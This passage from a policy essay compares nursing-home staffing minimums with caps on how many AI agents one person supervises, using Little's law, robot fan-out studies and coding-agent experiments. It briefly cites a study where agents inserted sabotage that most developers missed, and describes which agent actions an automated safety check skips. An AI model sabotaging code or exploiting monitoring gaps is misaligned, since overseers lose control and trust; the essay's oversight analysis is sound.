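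Care did not generally decline as the skill level of staff fell. The share of homes that inspectors cited for a severe deficiency fell by 60%, although total citations rose from 7.9 to 8.6 per home. Fewer residents had contractures (permanently stiffened joints), and there was no change in pressure ulcers or in the use of restraints, catheters and antipsychotic drugs. The standards changed the number of hours and the mix of grades at the same time, so these results cannot show whether the same extra hours would have done more good if registered nurses had worked more of them.

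Park studied a larger set of changes. Between 1998 and 2001, 16 states introduced or raised minimums, and Park compared homes there with homes in the other states, following 15,217 homes over time. Nonprofit homes that had to hire to comply added 0.206 hours per resident day, or about 12 minutes. Aides supplied 0.145 of those hours, or 70%. That is close to their 66% share of existing hours in low-staffed homes generally (1.66 of 2.51), so the increase does not look like substitution of aides for nurses. Registered nurses' hours also rose, by 0.034. For-profit homes in the same position added only about two minutes in total.

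This conflicts with the fall in registered nursing that Chen and Grabowski found, perhaps partly because state rules differed. By 2003, 32 of the 36 states with their own standards had a requirement for licensed nurses (registered or practical), but only nine had one specifically for registered nurses. Park's data also end in 2001, when several of the new rules had only just begun.

A third result comes from John Bowblis's 2011 national analysis of the years 1999 to 2004. According to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, he found that the effect of a higher minimum depended on how much a home relied on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. When the minimum rose, homes with many Medicaid residents hired more registered nurses, while homes with few reduced their licensed staff. Bowblis suggests that the second group could not raise their other fees to pay for more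 staff, and so met the requirement with aides. Higher minimums were associated with fewer pressure ulcers and deficiencies, but also with more use of catheters and antipsychotic drugs.

The most recent of these studies, by Rachel Werner and colleagues, appeared in *Health Affairs* in March 2026. It covers nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023, including 11 states that had no minimum at any point in that period. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania institute that Werner directs, the minimums raised staffing, mainly through practical nurses and aides, and closures did not increase. Homes took in about $546,000 more a year from patients and spent $273,000 more on labour. Werner calls the extra revenue a bit of a mystery. Homes may have admitted more of the better-paying Medicare patients, or states may have raised their Medicaid rates at the same time.

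All of these studies found more hours from aides, practical nurses or both. Their results for registered nurses differ, and none compared a uniform count with separate minimums in otherwise similar homes. Park's staffing figures are also imperfect, because they came from the homes themselves and covered the two weeks before an inspection, when a home could have added staff. County Health Rankings' *State-level minimum nurse staffing requirements for nursing homes* notes that some research designs leave out training, experience, turnover and the use of agency workers, any of which could hide an effect of the rules or be mistaken for one.

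### Work outside the count

Nursing homes also employ cleaners, kitchen staff and people who organise activities, but their hours did not count towards the minimums in California and Ohio. Chen and Grabowski found that homes cut this indirect care after the standards rose. They describe this as a multitasking problem, in which a regulator has several aims but regulates only some of them, and the employer cuts back on the rest.

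The best-staffed quarter of homes made the largest cuts in support staff, though most of them would not have needed more aides. The need to pay for required aides therefore does not easily explain why these homes dismissed cleaners. In Park's economic model, wages rise for every home in the area when low-staffed homes start hiring, so a home already above the minimum may also look for savings. Park also found that well-staffed for-profit homes reduced nursing by about three minutes per resident day, a small and only weakly significant estimate, and suggests that some employers may treat a minimum as all that safety requires.

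Florida introduced a minimum staffing level for nursing home aides in 2001. *The Unintended Consequences of Staffing Mandates in Florida Nursing Homes* (Thomas, Hyer and colleagues, 2010) followed homes there from 1999 to 2004 and found a significant fall in indirect-care hours per 100 residents. The fall was steepest in homes with few Medicaid residents, which received less extra money to pay for the aides. Because the study covers only Florida, it cannot rule out causes that affected homes across the country.

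Thomas and colleagues think homes may have passed part of the indirect work to the aides. If so, some of the hours Florida recorded as nursing care went to other chores. An aide who spends an hour of each shift clearing tables still counts for eight hours, so the official total can rise by more than the care residents receive. Cuts to indirect care might also help explain why the minimums Werner and colleagues studied did so little harm to homes' finances. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, points out that the Werner study did not examine changes such as a smaller housekeeping staff.

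### A minimum for each grade

The natural way to stop nursing homes from substituting aides for nurses is to set a separate minimum for each grade. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) adopted such a rule nationally in 2024. It required 3.48 nursing hours per resident day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. It also required a registered nurse on site at all times.

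The two minimums add up to 3.00 hours, and any grade of nursing staff can provide the remaining 0.48. The government's 2023 proposal included only the minimums for registered nurses and aides, so an hour from a practical nurse would not have counted toward either one. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, compared the proposal with an alternative that added 0.48 hours from any of the three grades. The final rule added the same amount, according to Altarum's *Nursing Home Staffing Shortages and the New Federal Nursing Home Standards*.

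In a home with 100 residents, the rule would have required 55 hours a day from registered nurses, 245 from aides and 48 from any mix of registered nurses, practical nurses and aides. The home could not have replaced any of the 55 registered nurse hours with aide hours, but it could have given all 48 flexible hours to aides and employed no practical nurses. Separate minimums therefore prevent substitution only when it would take a grade below its minimum. In a home with fewer than 44 residents, the requirement to have a registered nurse present 24 hours a day would have required more registered nurse hours than the ratio of 0.55 hours per resident.

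The rule never took effect. Congress passed a law in July 2025 that barred CMS from enforcing it until 30 September 2034, and two federal district courts struck down its main provisions. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care* (2025) then repealed the rule from February 2026 and restored the older requirement of a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day. CMS objected that the minimums were "one-size-fits-all" and ignored local labour supply and how ill a home's residents were. PHI replied that the rule had paired its minimums with an assessment of each home's needs, and that Congress had only postponed enforcement.

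The available evidence on separate minimums therefore comes from state rules. In 2018 California raised its total minimum to 3.5 hours and added a minimum of 2.4 hours for aides. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared California's nursing homes with those in neighbouring states and found that aide hours rose by 6.5% and total hours by 4.8%. Aides accounted for 0.15 of the 0.184 hours added, as one would expect when the law specifies aides. Only about 70% of homes met the new aide minimum, while 90% met the total. *The Impact of State Nursing Home Staffing Standards*, a national study from 2016, found that homes responded more strongly to requirements for licensed staff than to those for total staff, but still added less than the standards required.

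A legislature can also change which workers count toward the requirement. Florida required 3.6 hours of direct care, including 2.5 from aides and 1.0 from licensed nurses. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) explains that in 2022 the state cut the aides' share to 2.0 hours and let other workers, such as feeding assistants, supply the remaining 0.6. The total stayed at 3.6 hours, but a home could now meet it with less nursing.

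### Floors and ceilings

A staffing minimum and a cap on agents create opposite incentives. A minimum encourages employers to hire the cheapest workers who count towards it, while a cap encourages them to get as much work as possible from each agent. The cap therefore favours agents that are fast, can handle many kinds of task and have wide permissions, even if they cost more to run.

The refund desk shows how strong this incentive could be. Each of its 20 agents settles 30 claims a shift and takes 14.7 minutes to supervise. Suppose a vendor offers an agent that settles 90 claims with the same rate of escalations and spot checks. To handle 1,800 claims under a cap of 20 agents per supervisor, the shop would need 60 ordinary agents and three supervisors, or 20 fast agents and one supervisor. If a supervisor costs £200 a shift, the fast agents save £400 in wages. The shop could therefore pay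 up to £20 more per shift for each fast agent than for three ordinary ones.

The single supervisor would then have 882 minutes of work in a shift with 420 minutes available. Better agents might escalate less often, but even if they escalated only one claim in 40, the supervisor would still have 621 minutes of work. Merging agents is the extreme response to the same incentive.

A ceiling need not lower quality the way people feared aide substitution would. The agent that does the most work per place may also make fewer mistakes per claim, which gives an employer another reason to prefer it. The danger is that each supervisor's agents can do more work, and possibly more harm, while their number stays the same. A ceiling is also easier to comply with than a nursing ratio, because a shop short of supervisors can switch off some agents and let refunds take longer, while a nursing home short of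 staff still has residents to care for.

Work outside the count would probably move, as indirect care did. If the cap covers only agents, a shop has a reason to hand small refunds to a script that follows set rules and does no planning. That might be an improvement for simple claims, because a script is more predictable. But the supervisor may still have to deal with the script's errors, and the ratio of agents to people would not include that time.

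Some of the neglected work would be done by humans, because a cap does not require anyone to maintain tests, keep logs readable or answer customers who complain about a decision. Sumner could oversee 64 instances during the Bun port largely because an automatic test suite already existed. An employer who had to pay for more supervisors might spend less on the people who maintain such tests. Each supervisor would then oversee fewer agents but be less likely to notice their mistakes.

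Park's finding about well-staffed homes suggests another risk, though the evidence is thin. If some employers treat a minimum as the proper level, others might treat a cap of 20 as official approval for 20. A shop with eight agents per supervisor could then move up to the limit.

### Limits by class of agent

A rule could copy the separate nursing minimums by dividing agents into classes. For example, it might allow 20 agents per supervisor, of which no more than five could make payments. The state studies give some reason to expect employers to respond to such a sub-limit, since nursing homes responded to the grades that the rules specified. The sub-limit would also take account of possible harm, which a plain headcount does not.

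All 20 agents at the refund desk make payments, so the shop would have to reorganise. It could have 15 agents look up claims and draft decisions while the other five send the money, at 120 payments each per shift. This would help because fewer agents would hold the payment permission, and a supervisor who suspected a fault could stop all refunds by stopping five agents. But the desk would still pay out the same 600 refunds per shift, and the five paying agents might just carry out whatever the other 15 decided. If each drafted decision needed as much checking as before, the supervisor would have no less work. A merged agent with permission to pay would also take only one of the five places, however many threads it ran.

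The strongest objection is that classes of agent go out of date quickly. Nursing grades change slowly, and a nurse's licence comes from an outside body and lasts for years. A class based on the model, such as "basic" or "advanced", could be outdated within months. Moonshot tripled the maximum size of its swarms from one model version to the next. A vendor's update could also move an agent into a different class without the employer changing anything, so the supervisor might exceed a sub-limit overnight.

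Classes based on permissions should last longer. Permission to send payments will mean the same thing when the next model arrives, and an inspector can check what the employer reports against the payment service's records. But these classes are still coarse. An agent that can refund at most £5 would count the same as one that can refund £5,000. A regulator could add a class for each band of value, but each added band would bring the rule closer to a system of weights.

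Having few classes also means employers gain more from getting an agent into a less strict one. If agents that may only draft a payment fall outside the strict class, employers will label as many agents as they can "drafting agents", even where a script sends every draft automatically. The strict class would have to be defined to cover any agent whose output leads to a payment without a person's decision. Employers would then press for exceptions, and Florida's treatment of feeding assistants shows that a legislature may grant them.

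### Who qualifies as a supervisor

The nursing evidence applies most directly to the supervisors in the ratio. A cap on agents per supervisor also sets a minimum number of supervisors, so a company with 200 agents and a cap of 20 needs at least ten. If any employee qualifies, the company will probably appoint the ten cheapest, or give the title to people who already have other jobs.

Counting hours, as nursing homes do, would partly solve this. A manager who spends two hours of an eight-hour shift watching agents would count as a quarter of a supervisor and could supervise five agents under a cap of 20. But only hours spent supervising should count. When Altarum estimated how many nursing homes could meet the federal standard for registered nurses, it included nurses in administrative posts as well as those giving direct care. A cap based on job titles could likewise count managers who never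 review a case.

A ratio averaged over the day would not be enough for agents that work at night. A company could have ten supervisors on duty by day and none at three in the morning, while its agents kept making payments. The repealed federal rule dealt with a similar gap by requiring a registered nurse on site around the clock, whatever the ratio. The equivalent for agents would be to allow outward actions only while a qualified supervisor is on duty.

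No licensing body decides who is competent to supervise AI agents, so the rule would have to define the qualification. A technical certificate might not be the most useful qualification. A supervisor at the refund desk needs to know the shop's refund policy, recognise a suspicious claim and have the authority to stop payments. Someone who had handled refunds by hand for a year could be a better supervisor than a programmer who had not, although the nursing studies cannot show whether this is true.

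Training on the particular system is easier to require and verify. In the early 2000s, California did not count temporary nursing-home workers towards its minimum until they had received eight hours of orientation, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy. A similar rule could leave supervisors out of the count until they had practised stopping the agents and reading their logs, and could require new training when the agents gained new permissions. But attendance does not prove that a person has learned the material, and an employer would have an incentive to make the course as short as the rule allowed.

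Strict qualifications could also make supervisors scarce. When CMS repealed the federal rule, it cited a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses and argued that rural homes might close because they could not recruit. An organisation can reduce its agents more easily than a nursing home can reduce its residents, so the objection is weaker for agents. It still has some force for a small organisation that relies on agents and has nobody who qualifies. Such an organisation might share a qualified supervisor with several others. The cap would then have to apply to all of that person's agents together. Otherwise one supervisor could take 20 agents at each of five companies, and each company would report being within the limit.

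## Counting tasks in progress

The refund desk handles the same 600 claims however the shop arranges its agents, so a rule could limit claims instead of agents. A task in progress is delegated work that an agent has started but not yet finished or handed back. The desk averages 20 tasks in progress in arrangements A, B and C, and merging the agents would not change that count, because each agent, subagent or thread has one claim open at a time.

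Counting tasks also gives a shop no reason to drop its reviewers. If each loop in the Bun port handled one fix at a time, it would count as one task with or without its reviewing instances. For refunds, an inspector can check the count fairly easily, because the shop records when each claim opens and closes, and the customer knows when the money arrived.

The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what one task is, and that is usually whoever writes the agents' instructions.

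### Where a task starts and stops

Combining or splitting work that an agent does in sequence doesn't change the number of tasks in progress. Suppose the shop gives each of its 20 agents a batch of 30 claims in the morning and calls the batch one task. Each agent works through its claims one at a time over the whole eight hours, so there are still 20 tasks in progress. If the shop instead splits every claim into a lookup, a decision and a payment, and each stage starts when the previous one ends, only one stage of each claim is open at a time and the count is again 20.

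The definition of a task greatly affects the count when the parts run at the same time. A merged agent could open 30 claims at once, count them as a single task and finish them all in 16 minutes. Twenty such batches, one after another, would finish the day's 600 claims in under five and a half hours. The count would never exceed one, even with 30 claims open. An orchestrator told to handle today's refunds would also have one task in progress from morning until evening.

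A rule could prevent this by tying the task to something that an outsider creates, such as a customer's claim, a supplier's invoice or a patient's appointment, because the shop cannot merge two customers. But in a lot of agent work, no outsider determines where one task ends and the next begins. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who runs three coding sessions for three tickets: a new feature, a bug and some tests. When the first session finishes, the developer reviews the result and asks for a dark colour theme as well. That request could count as a fourth task or as the rest of the first one, and the developer could also have put all three tickets into one.

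Deciding when a task ends is as hard as deciding when it begins. When a refund agent escalates a claim, it hands the claim back, so the claim drops out of the count just as the supervisor's work on it begins. Escalations take 180 of the supervisor's 294 minutes. If the supervisor went to a two-hour meeting, seven or eight escalations would pile up while the count stayed at 20 tasks in progress. If coding agents finished 50 changes overnight, the developer would start the morning with 50 changes to review and no tasks in progress.

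The better definition keeps a task open until a person has dealt with everything that needs human attention. A cap would then slow the agents down when the supervisor fell behind, because waiting escalations would take places that could otherwise go to new claims. But the employer might respond by discouraging escalations or pressing the supervisor to approve cases quickly. The cap would also do nothing for the 513 claims per shift that no person is due to look at, which leave the count as soon as the agent pays them.

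### From tasks to workload

The number of tasks in progress depends on how often tasks start and how long each one stays open. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the relation:

tasks in progress = tasks started per hour × hours each task stays in progress

At the refund desk, 75 claims arrive an hour and each is in progress for an average of 16 minutes, so an average of 20 claims are in progress at once (75 × 16/60). The law applies to averages over a long period in which the agents eventually finish what they start. It holds whether claims arrive evenly or in bursts, and whatever order the agents take them in.

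The supervisor's load depends on the number of claims that pass through the desk, so the formula has to be turned round to get from a cap to a workload. Each claim takes 0.49 minutes of supervision on average (294 minutes ÷ 600 claims), although most take none and a few take six minutes. Therefore:

supervision minutes per hour = (tasks in progress ÷ hours each stays in progress) × supervision minutes per task

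For the desk, this gives 20 ÷ (16/60) × 0.49 = 36.75 minutes an hour, or 294 minutes over the shift. Because the formula divides by the time each task stays open, the supervisor's load rises when the agents get faster, even if the count stays the same. The table shows this effect, assuming the shares of claims escalated and spot-checked do not change.

| | Agents half as fast | Agents as described | Agents four times as fast |
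|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per claim | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| Claims in progress | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claims per hour | 37.5 | 75 | 300 |
| Supervision minutes per shift | 147 | 294 | 1,176 |
| Utilisation of 420 minutes | 35% | 70% | 280% |

With the fast agents, a six-minute escalation arrives every four minutes. The supervisor could not keep up even without spot checks, yet the desk would comply with a cap of 20. To keep the load at 294 minutes, the cap would have to fall from 20 to five when the fast agents arrived.

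Faster agents also leave the supervisor less time to step in. A supervisor who notices after ten minutes that an agent has misread a claim can still stop a payment that goes out in the sixteenth minute, but not one that went out in the fourth. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when agents delegate to one another, the pace and scale of activity increase, which shortens the time between a failure and its consequences.

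A cap on tasks in progress can penalize a desk for using careful agents. If an agent rechecked every decision before paying and took 20 minutes per claim instead of 16, the desk would have 25 claims in progress at an intake of 75 an hour. Under a cap of 20, it would have to cut its intake to 60 an hour, but it could stay at 75 if the agent skipped the recheck.

A count of tasks in progress also includes claims that are only waiting for a customer. Suppose one customer in ten has to send a photograph and takes a day to do it. Sixty extra claims would be open at any moment without needing any attention. The regulator could exclude claims that are waiting for a customer, but an operator could then keep surplus claims out of the count by having the agents ask for photographs they didn't need.

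Existing limits on concurrent work cover activities that nobody can easily speed up. Part 107 of the US aviation regulations allows a person to fly only one small drone at a time, unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays an anaesthetist at the rate for medical direction only if the anaesthetist directs no more than four cases at once. An anaesthetic has to last as long as the operation, so four concurrent cases mean roughly the same workload from one year to the next. But a software update can cut the time an agent takes on a task by three-quarters overnight, so a supervisor could have many more tasks to check under the same cap.

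### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have spent more than 20 years on the question of how many machines one person can run, and their main measure includes the times that a plain count leaves out. Fan-out is an estimate of the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it in 2003 from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing above an acceptable minimum after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. (Olsen and Goodrich call this second quantity interaction effort, because much of it is thinking, which a stopwatch cannot capture.)

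The share of an operator's time that one robot takes up is its attention demand, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time

For example, a coding agent that needs three minutes of attention and then works acceptably for 27 minutes has an attention demand of 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, and a fan-out of 10.

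Neglect time is a poor target by itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can lengthen it just by slowing a robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot could also work alone for hours once someone has described its surroundings in formal logic, but writing the description might take so long that the operator has less free time than before. Writing a three-page brief for a coding agent may cause the same problem.

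A year later, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a version that is easier to measure. They replaced neglect time with activity time, the period for which a robot makes progress after a command:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Overlap is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also working. A car moves almost all the time its driver is steering, so its overlap is close to 1, but its neglect time is so tiny that nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for months, so its overlap is zero and its fan-out is very high. When overlap is 1, the formula is the same as the earlier one. If the coding agent stops while its supervisor reads and replies, overlap is zero and its fan-out drops from 10 to 9.

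Olsen and Wood made the change because their first measurements of neglect time were too long. They had placed simulated robots at random points and timed how long each ran by itself. Real users didn't wait that long. They redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones.

For the refund desk, fan-out gives the same answer as Little's law. An activity time of 16 minutes and an average interaction time of 0.49 minutes allow about 33 claims in progress if the supervisor attends for the whole shift. If the supervisor is available for 420 of the 480 minutes, the number is 28, the same as the cap on agents that would just fit arrangement A. If the agents worked four times as fast, the number of claims would be seven. Fan-out is therefore a cap on tasks in progress, recalculated whenever either time changes.

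### Why the formula gives too high a number

The calculation treats interaction time as fixed, but Olsen and Wood expected it to grow with the number of robots. They divided it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and issuing the command. With more robots, the supervisor has more to scan and the situations differ more, so choosing and recalling take longer. An employer who measured interaction time with five agents per supervisor would underestimate it for 20.

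Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the measure also ignores false alarms. Operators are supposed to turn only to robots whose performance has dropped, but they spend some of their time on robots that were doing fine. Needless escalations at a refund desk take up a supervisor's time in the same way.

The most detailed correction concerns waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from the fact that a person can work on only one complex problem at a time. A second drone with a problem has to wait in a queue. A drone also waits, sometimes for much longer, if the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They add both waits to the interaction time:

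fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the coding agent waits six minutes on average for its supervisor's attention, its fan-out falls from 10 to 27 ÷ (3 + 6) + 1, or 4.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them military personnel or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each had one of four levels of computer support, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Including the waits lowered the predicted maximum number of drones in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%. The 36% fall occurred with the most automated system, where queues should have mattered least.

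Most of the waiting came from problems that the operator had failed to notice. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Cummings and Mitchell recorded such a wait only when a drone needed help and the operator was not busy with another task, so the operators had time to act but didn't know they should. A rule that only protected the supervisor's free time would not have helped them. Operators whose software highlighted future bottlenecks did badly in the busy sessions, apparently because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

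The percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level of support. The formula also treats the drones as identical and independent. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a person can manage.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, return to the users who intervened too early. They argue that neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage by itself with how long the person thinks it can. The robot's real ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and the actual number falls further below that bound as the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate widens. Suppose the supervisor of the coding agent doesn't trust it and checks on it after 12 minutes instead of 27. By the 2003 formula, fan-out would be (3 + 12) ÷ 3, or 5, even though the agent hasn't changed. A supervisor who trusted the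 agent too much would return late and find it stuck or, worse, working on the wrong thing.

In their study, both commonly used models overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had predicted, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*, also from 2025, confirmed the improvement in a second experiment in a different setting. A cap is harder to set because the right number depends on who the supervisor is and how well that person knows the agents, so a new employee and an experienced one would need different limits for identical work.

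Measured values are often much lower than the figures vendors quote for swarms. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, so each robot took up 43% and 60% of the operator's time, respectively. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users reached a plateau at about eight simulated robots, but it also found tasks with no plateau. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, the number of aircraft per operator ranged from one to 12, depending largely on how much the aircraft could do by themselves.

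### How busy a supervisor can be

A supervisor with just enough time for the expected work will fall behind when several cases arrive together. The usual rule of thumb is that performance suffers once utilisation passes 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier publications for this rule, one of which Cummings co-wrote. Their own experiment measured waiting times and did not test the threshold. The figure comes from research on people controlling vehicles, so it is at best a starting point for people who approve refunds or review code.

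The amount of work a 70% threshold allows also depends on which total it is measured against. Cummings and Mitchell define utilisation as busy time divided by the whole time the system is operating. The refund desk's 294 minutes are 70% of the supervisor's 420 available minutes, but only 61% of the 480-minute shift. An employer who applied the threshold to the full shift could add 42 minutes of work.

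Queueing theory gives a reason to expect trouble before 100%, though not at any particular point. In the simplest model, one person handles cases that arrive at random and vary in length, and the average wait before the person gets to a case is:

average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × average handling time

For cases that take six minutes on average, the average wait is six minutes at 50% utilisation, 14 minutes at 70% and 54 minutes at 90%. The wait rises faster as utilisation increases, with no sudden change at 70%. A cap of 28 agents or 28 claims in progress would bring the refund desk to 98% utilisation, where the model predicts an average wait of nearly five hours, although the shift would end before the queue grew that long. An employer who wants prompt answers to escalations would have to keep the cap closer to 20.

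The acceptable wait depends on the work. A customer can wait an hour for a refund decision, and an agent that has stopped to ask a question does no harm in the meantime. An agent that keeps working while something is wrong is more dangerous, so its supervisor needs more spare time.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving a margin, though it doesn't establish how large it should be. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo ran an experiment with teams of operators and then a computer simulation, which suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Too little work is also a risk, because operators with little to do get bored and complacent, and may lose track of the machines just as overloaded ones do.

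A low utilisation figure can also conceal an overload, because a supervisor who approves cases by reflex finishes each one faster. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure oversight saturation. They warn that it can persist for a long time before any specific failure reveals it, and that people may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge the work at all.

Time spent with an agent is therefore uncertain evidence of supervision. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described staying active in long exchanges with an AI system without thinking about the content. One started checking again only after the system cited an article that did not exist. Interviewees also said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the system produced its output.

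### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest ratio in the robotics literature, about 100 robots to one person, seems to contradict these small numbers. It comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams sent mixed swarms of air and ground robots through urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's swarm commander during the final exercise. The commander completed the missions, but the estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold.

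An algorithm produced the estimate by combining five components of workload. According to Oregon State University (2024), where Adams works, the data came from physiological sensors, and commanders also reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the same source, Adams said the overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

The commander could manage so many because one order can go to many robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another system from the same programme, explains that sharing a command among several robots greatly reduces the interaction time per robot. Suppose an order takes two minutes to give and keeps a robot busy for ten. One person can then run six robots separately, since (2 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6. If each order goes to a group of 20, the same person can run six groups, or 120 robots.

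The task count would be six orders in both cases, while the robot count would rise from six to 120. On this evidence, the number of tasks is the better guide to the commander's load. ZME Science reports that overload often came when the commander had to devise new tactics or reassign work, and had less to do with the number of robots. Similarly, twenty agents following one instruction may take less supervision than five that each need their own.

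In three experiments, Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that group commands are necessary for very large teams but reduce how well an operator can observe and direct any one robot. Losing a single drone in a military exercise may not matter much, but a wrong refund matters to the customer even if the other 599 are correct. An employer who supervises agents in groups therefore needs some other way to catch individual errors.

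Adams and colleagues show that a trained person can complete missions with 100 robots under field conditions. A cap on AI agents is supposed to let the supervisor notice and correct every harmful error, which is a stricter standard than completing a mission. The exercises were also short compared with a working year of eight-hour shifts.

### Developers with several agents at once

Coding agents are the closest comparison, because many developers now supervise several of them every day. Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Columbia University interviewed 14 experienced developers at their own organisation. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. No one had run more than eight in their normal setup, though one person had also sent small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

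All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. One developer, who ran five or six at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions" from the machine, which suggests a utilisation close to 100%. Others found that a session had been waiting for an answer, or came back to a window and couldn't remember what they had asked for. Cummings and Mitchell measured the same kinds of queues and unnoticed problems in drone supervision.

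The developers could run more sessions when the tasks were separate. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One found that reconciling overlapping work in the same code took longer than doing the jobs one at a time would have. A cap on tasks in progress would count three overlapping tasks the same as three separate ones, although the overlapping ones are harder to supervise.

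Long and colleagues then tested a tool that plans the work, logs each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on two sets of six coding tickets, with 20 minutes for each set. They used the tool for only one of the sets.

| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
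| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

A better display therefore raised the number of agents by about one. In Olsen and Wood's terms, it probably shortened the time developers spent choosing which agent to attend to and recalling what that agent was doing. It did not significantly improve their sense of control or how successful they thought they were at redirecting an agent.

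The experiment's tickets also didn't require anyone to review code or merge changes, which is the part of the job that matters most for a cap. Developers who had to check every line might have managed fewer agents, with or without the tool. Long and colleagues cite another study, of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by an agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

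An employer could reasonably estimate that a developer can keep three or four sessions busy with current tools. Whether the developer can also check all their output depends heavily on how much code each session writes in an hour.

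## Counting actions per hour

A cap could limit how many actions a supervisor's agents take in an hour, regardless of how many agents there are or how many tasks they have open. For example, a rule might allow each supervisor's agents 1,000 actions an hour. The rule would then have to define an action, which could mean at least five different things.

### What counts as one action

The smallest candidate unit is the model call, one request to the language model for its next output. The number of calls depends heavily on how the software groups the agent's actions. A refund agent might take 12 actions per claim, made up of ten lookups, a message and a payment. If it calls the model before each action and once more to finish, it makes 13 calls. If the model requests all ten lookups in one reply and the message and payment in a second, the same claim takes three calls, including the one to finish.

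A tool call is one use of a tool, such as a database search or a payment. It is closest to the ordinary meaning of an action because it is where the model's output takes effect outside the agent. A narrower unit counts only outward actions, and a rule could count just one kind, such as payments. The last candidate is the approval request, in which the agent asks a person for approval before going ahead.

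| Unit | Per hour at the refund desk | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | 225 to 975 | 75 claims × 3 to 13 calls |
| Tool call | 900 | 75 claims × 12 |
| Outward action | 150 | 75 messages and 75 payments |
| Payment | 75 | 75 claims × 1 |
| Approval request | 3.75 | 30 escalations ÷ 8 hours |

Even counting tool calls requires a rule for where each one ends. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the coding agent's actions that treats a chain of linked commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check assesses what the script does, because the command that starts it may look harmless. File reads and searches skip the check since they cannot change anything, and edits inside the project's folder skip it since the developer can review them afterwards. The check covers web requests because an agent can leak a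 password by including it in the address it requests.

### What the count gets right

Payments per hour stay at 75 in all four arrangements of the refund desk. Tool calls per hour vary a little. If handing a claim to a subagent counts as an action, arrangement B has 975 an hour instead of 900. In arrangement D, the checking agent might make ten lookups for each of the 20 escalations it settles, which would add 25 an hour.

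Unlike a count of tasks in progress, an hourly count also rises when the agents speed up. Agents four times as fast could settle 300 claims an hour, but a cap of 100 payments an hour would limit them to a third of that. An inspector could check the count against the payment service's own records.

The cap can be set from the supervisor's time as long as the mix of claims is steady. Each claim takes an average of 0.49 minutes of supervision, and the supervisor has 52.5 minutes available per hour, enough for 107 payments. If the share of escalated claims doubled from one in twenty to one in ten, the desk would still make 75 payments an hour, but the supervisor would need 468 minutes a shift and have only 420.

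### One call, a thousand changes

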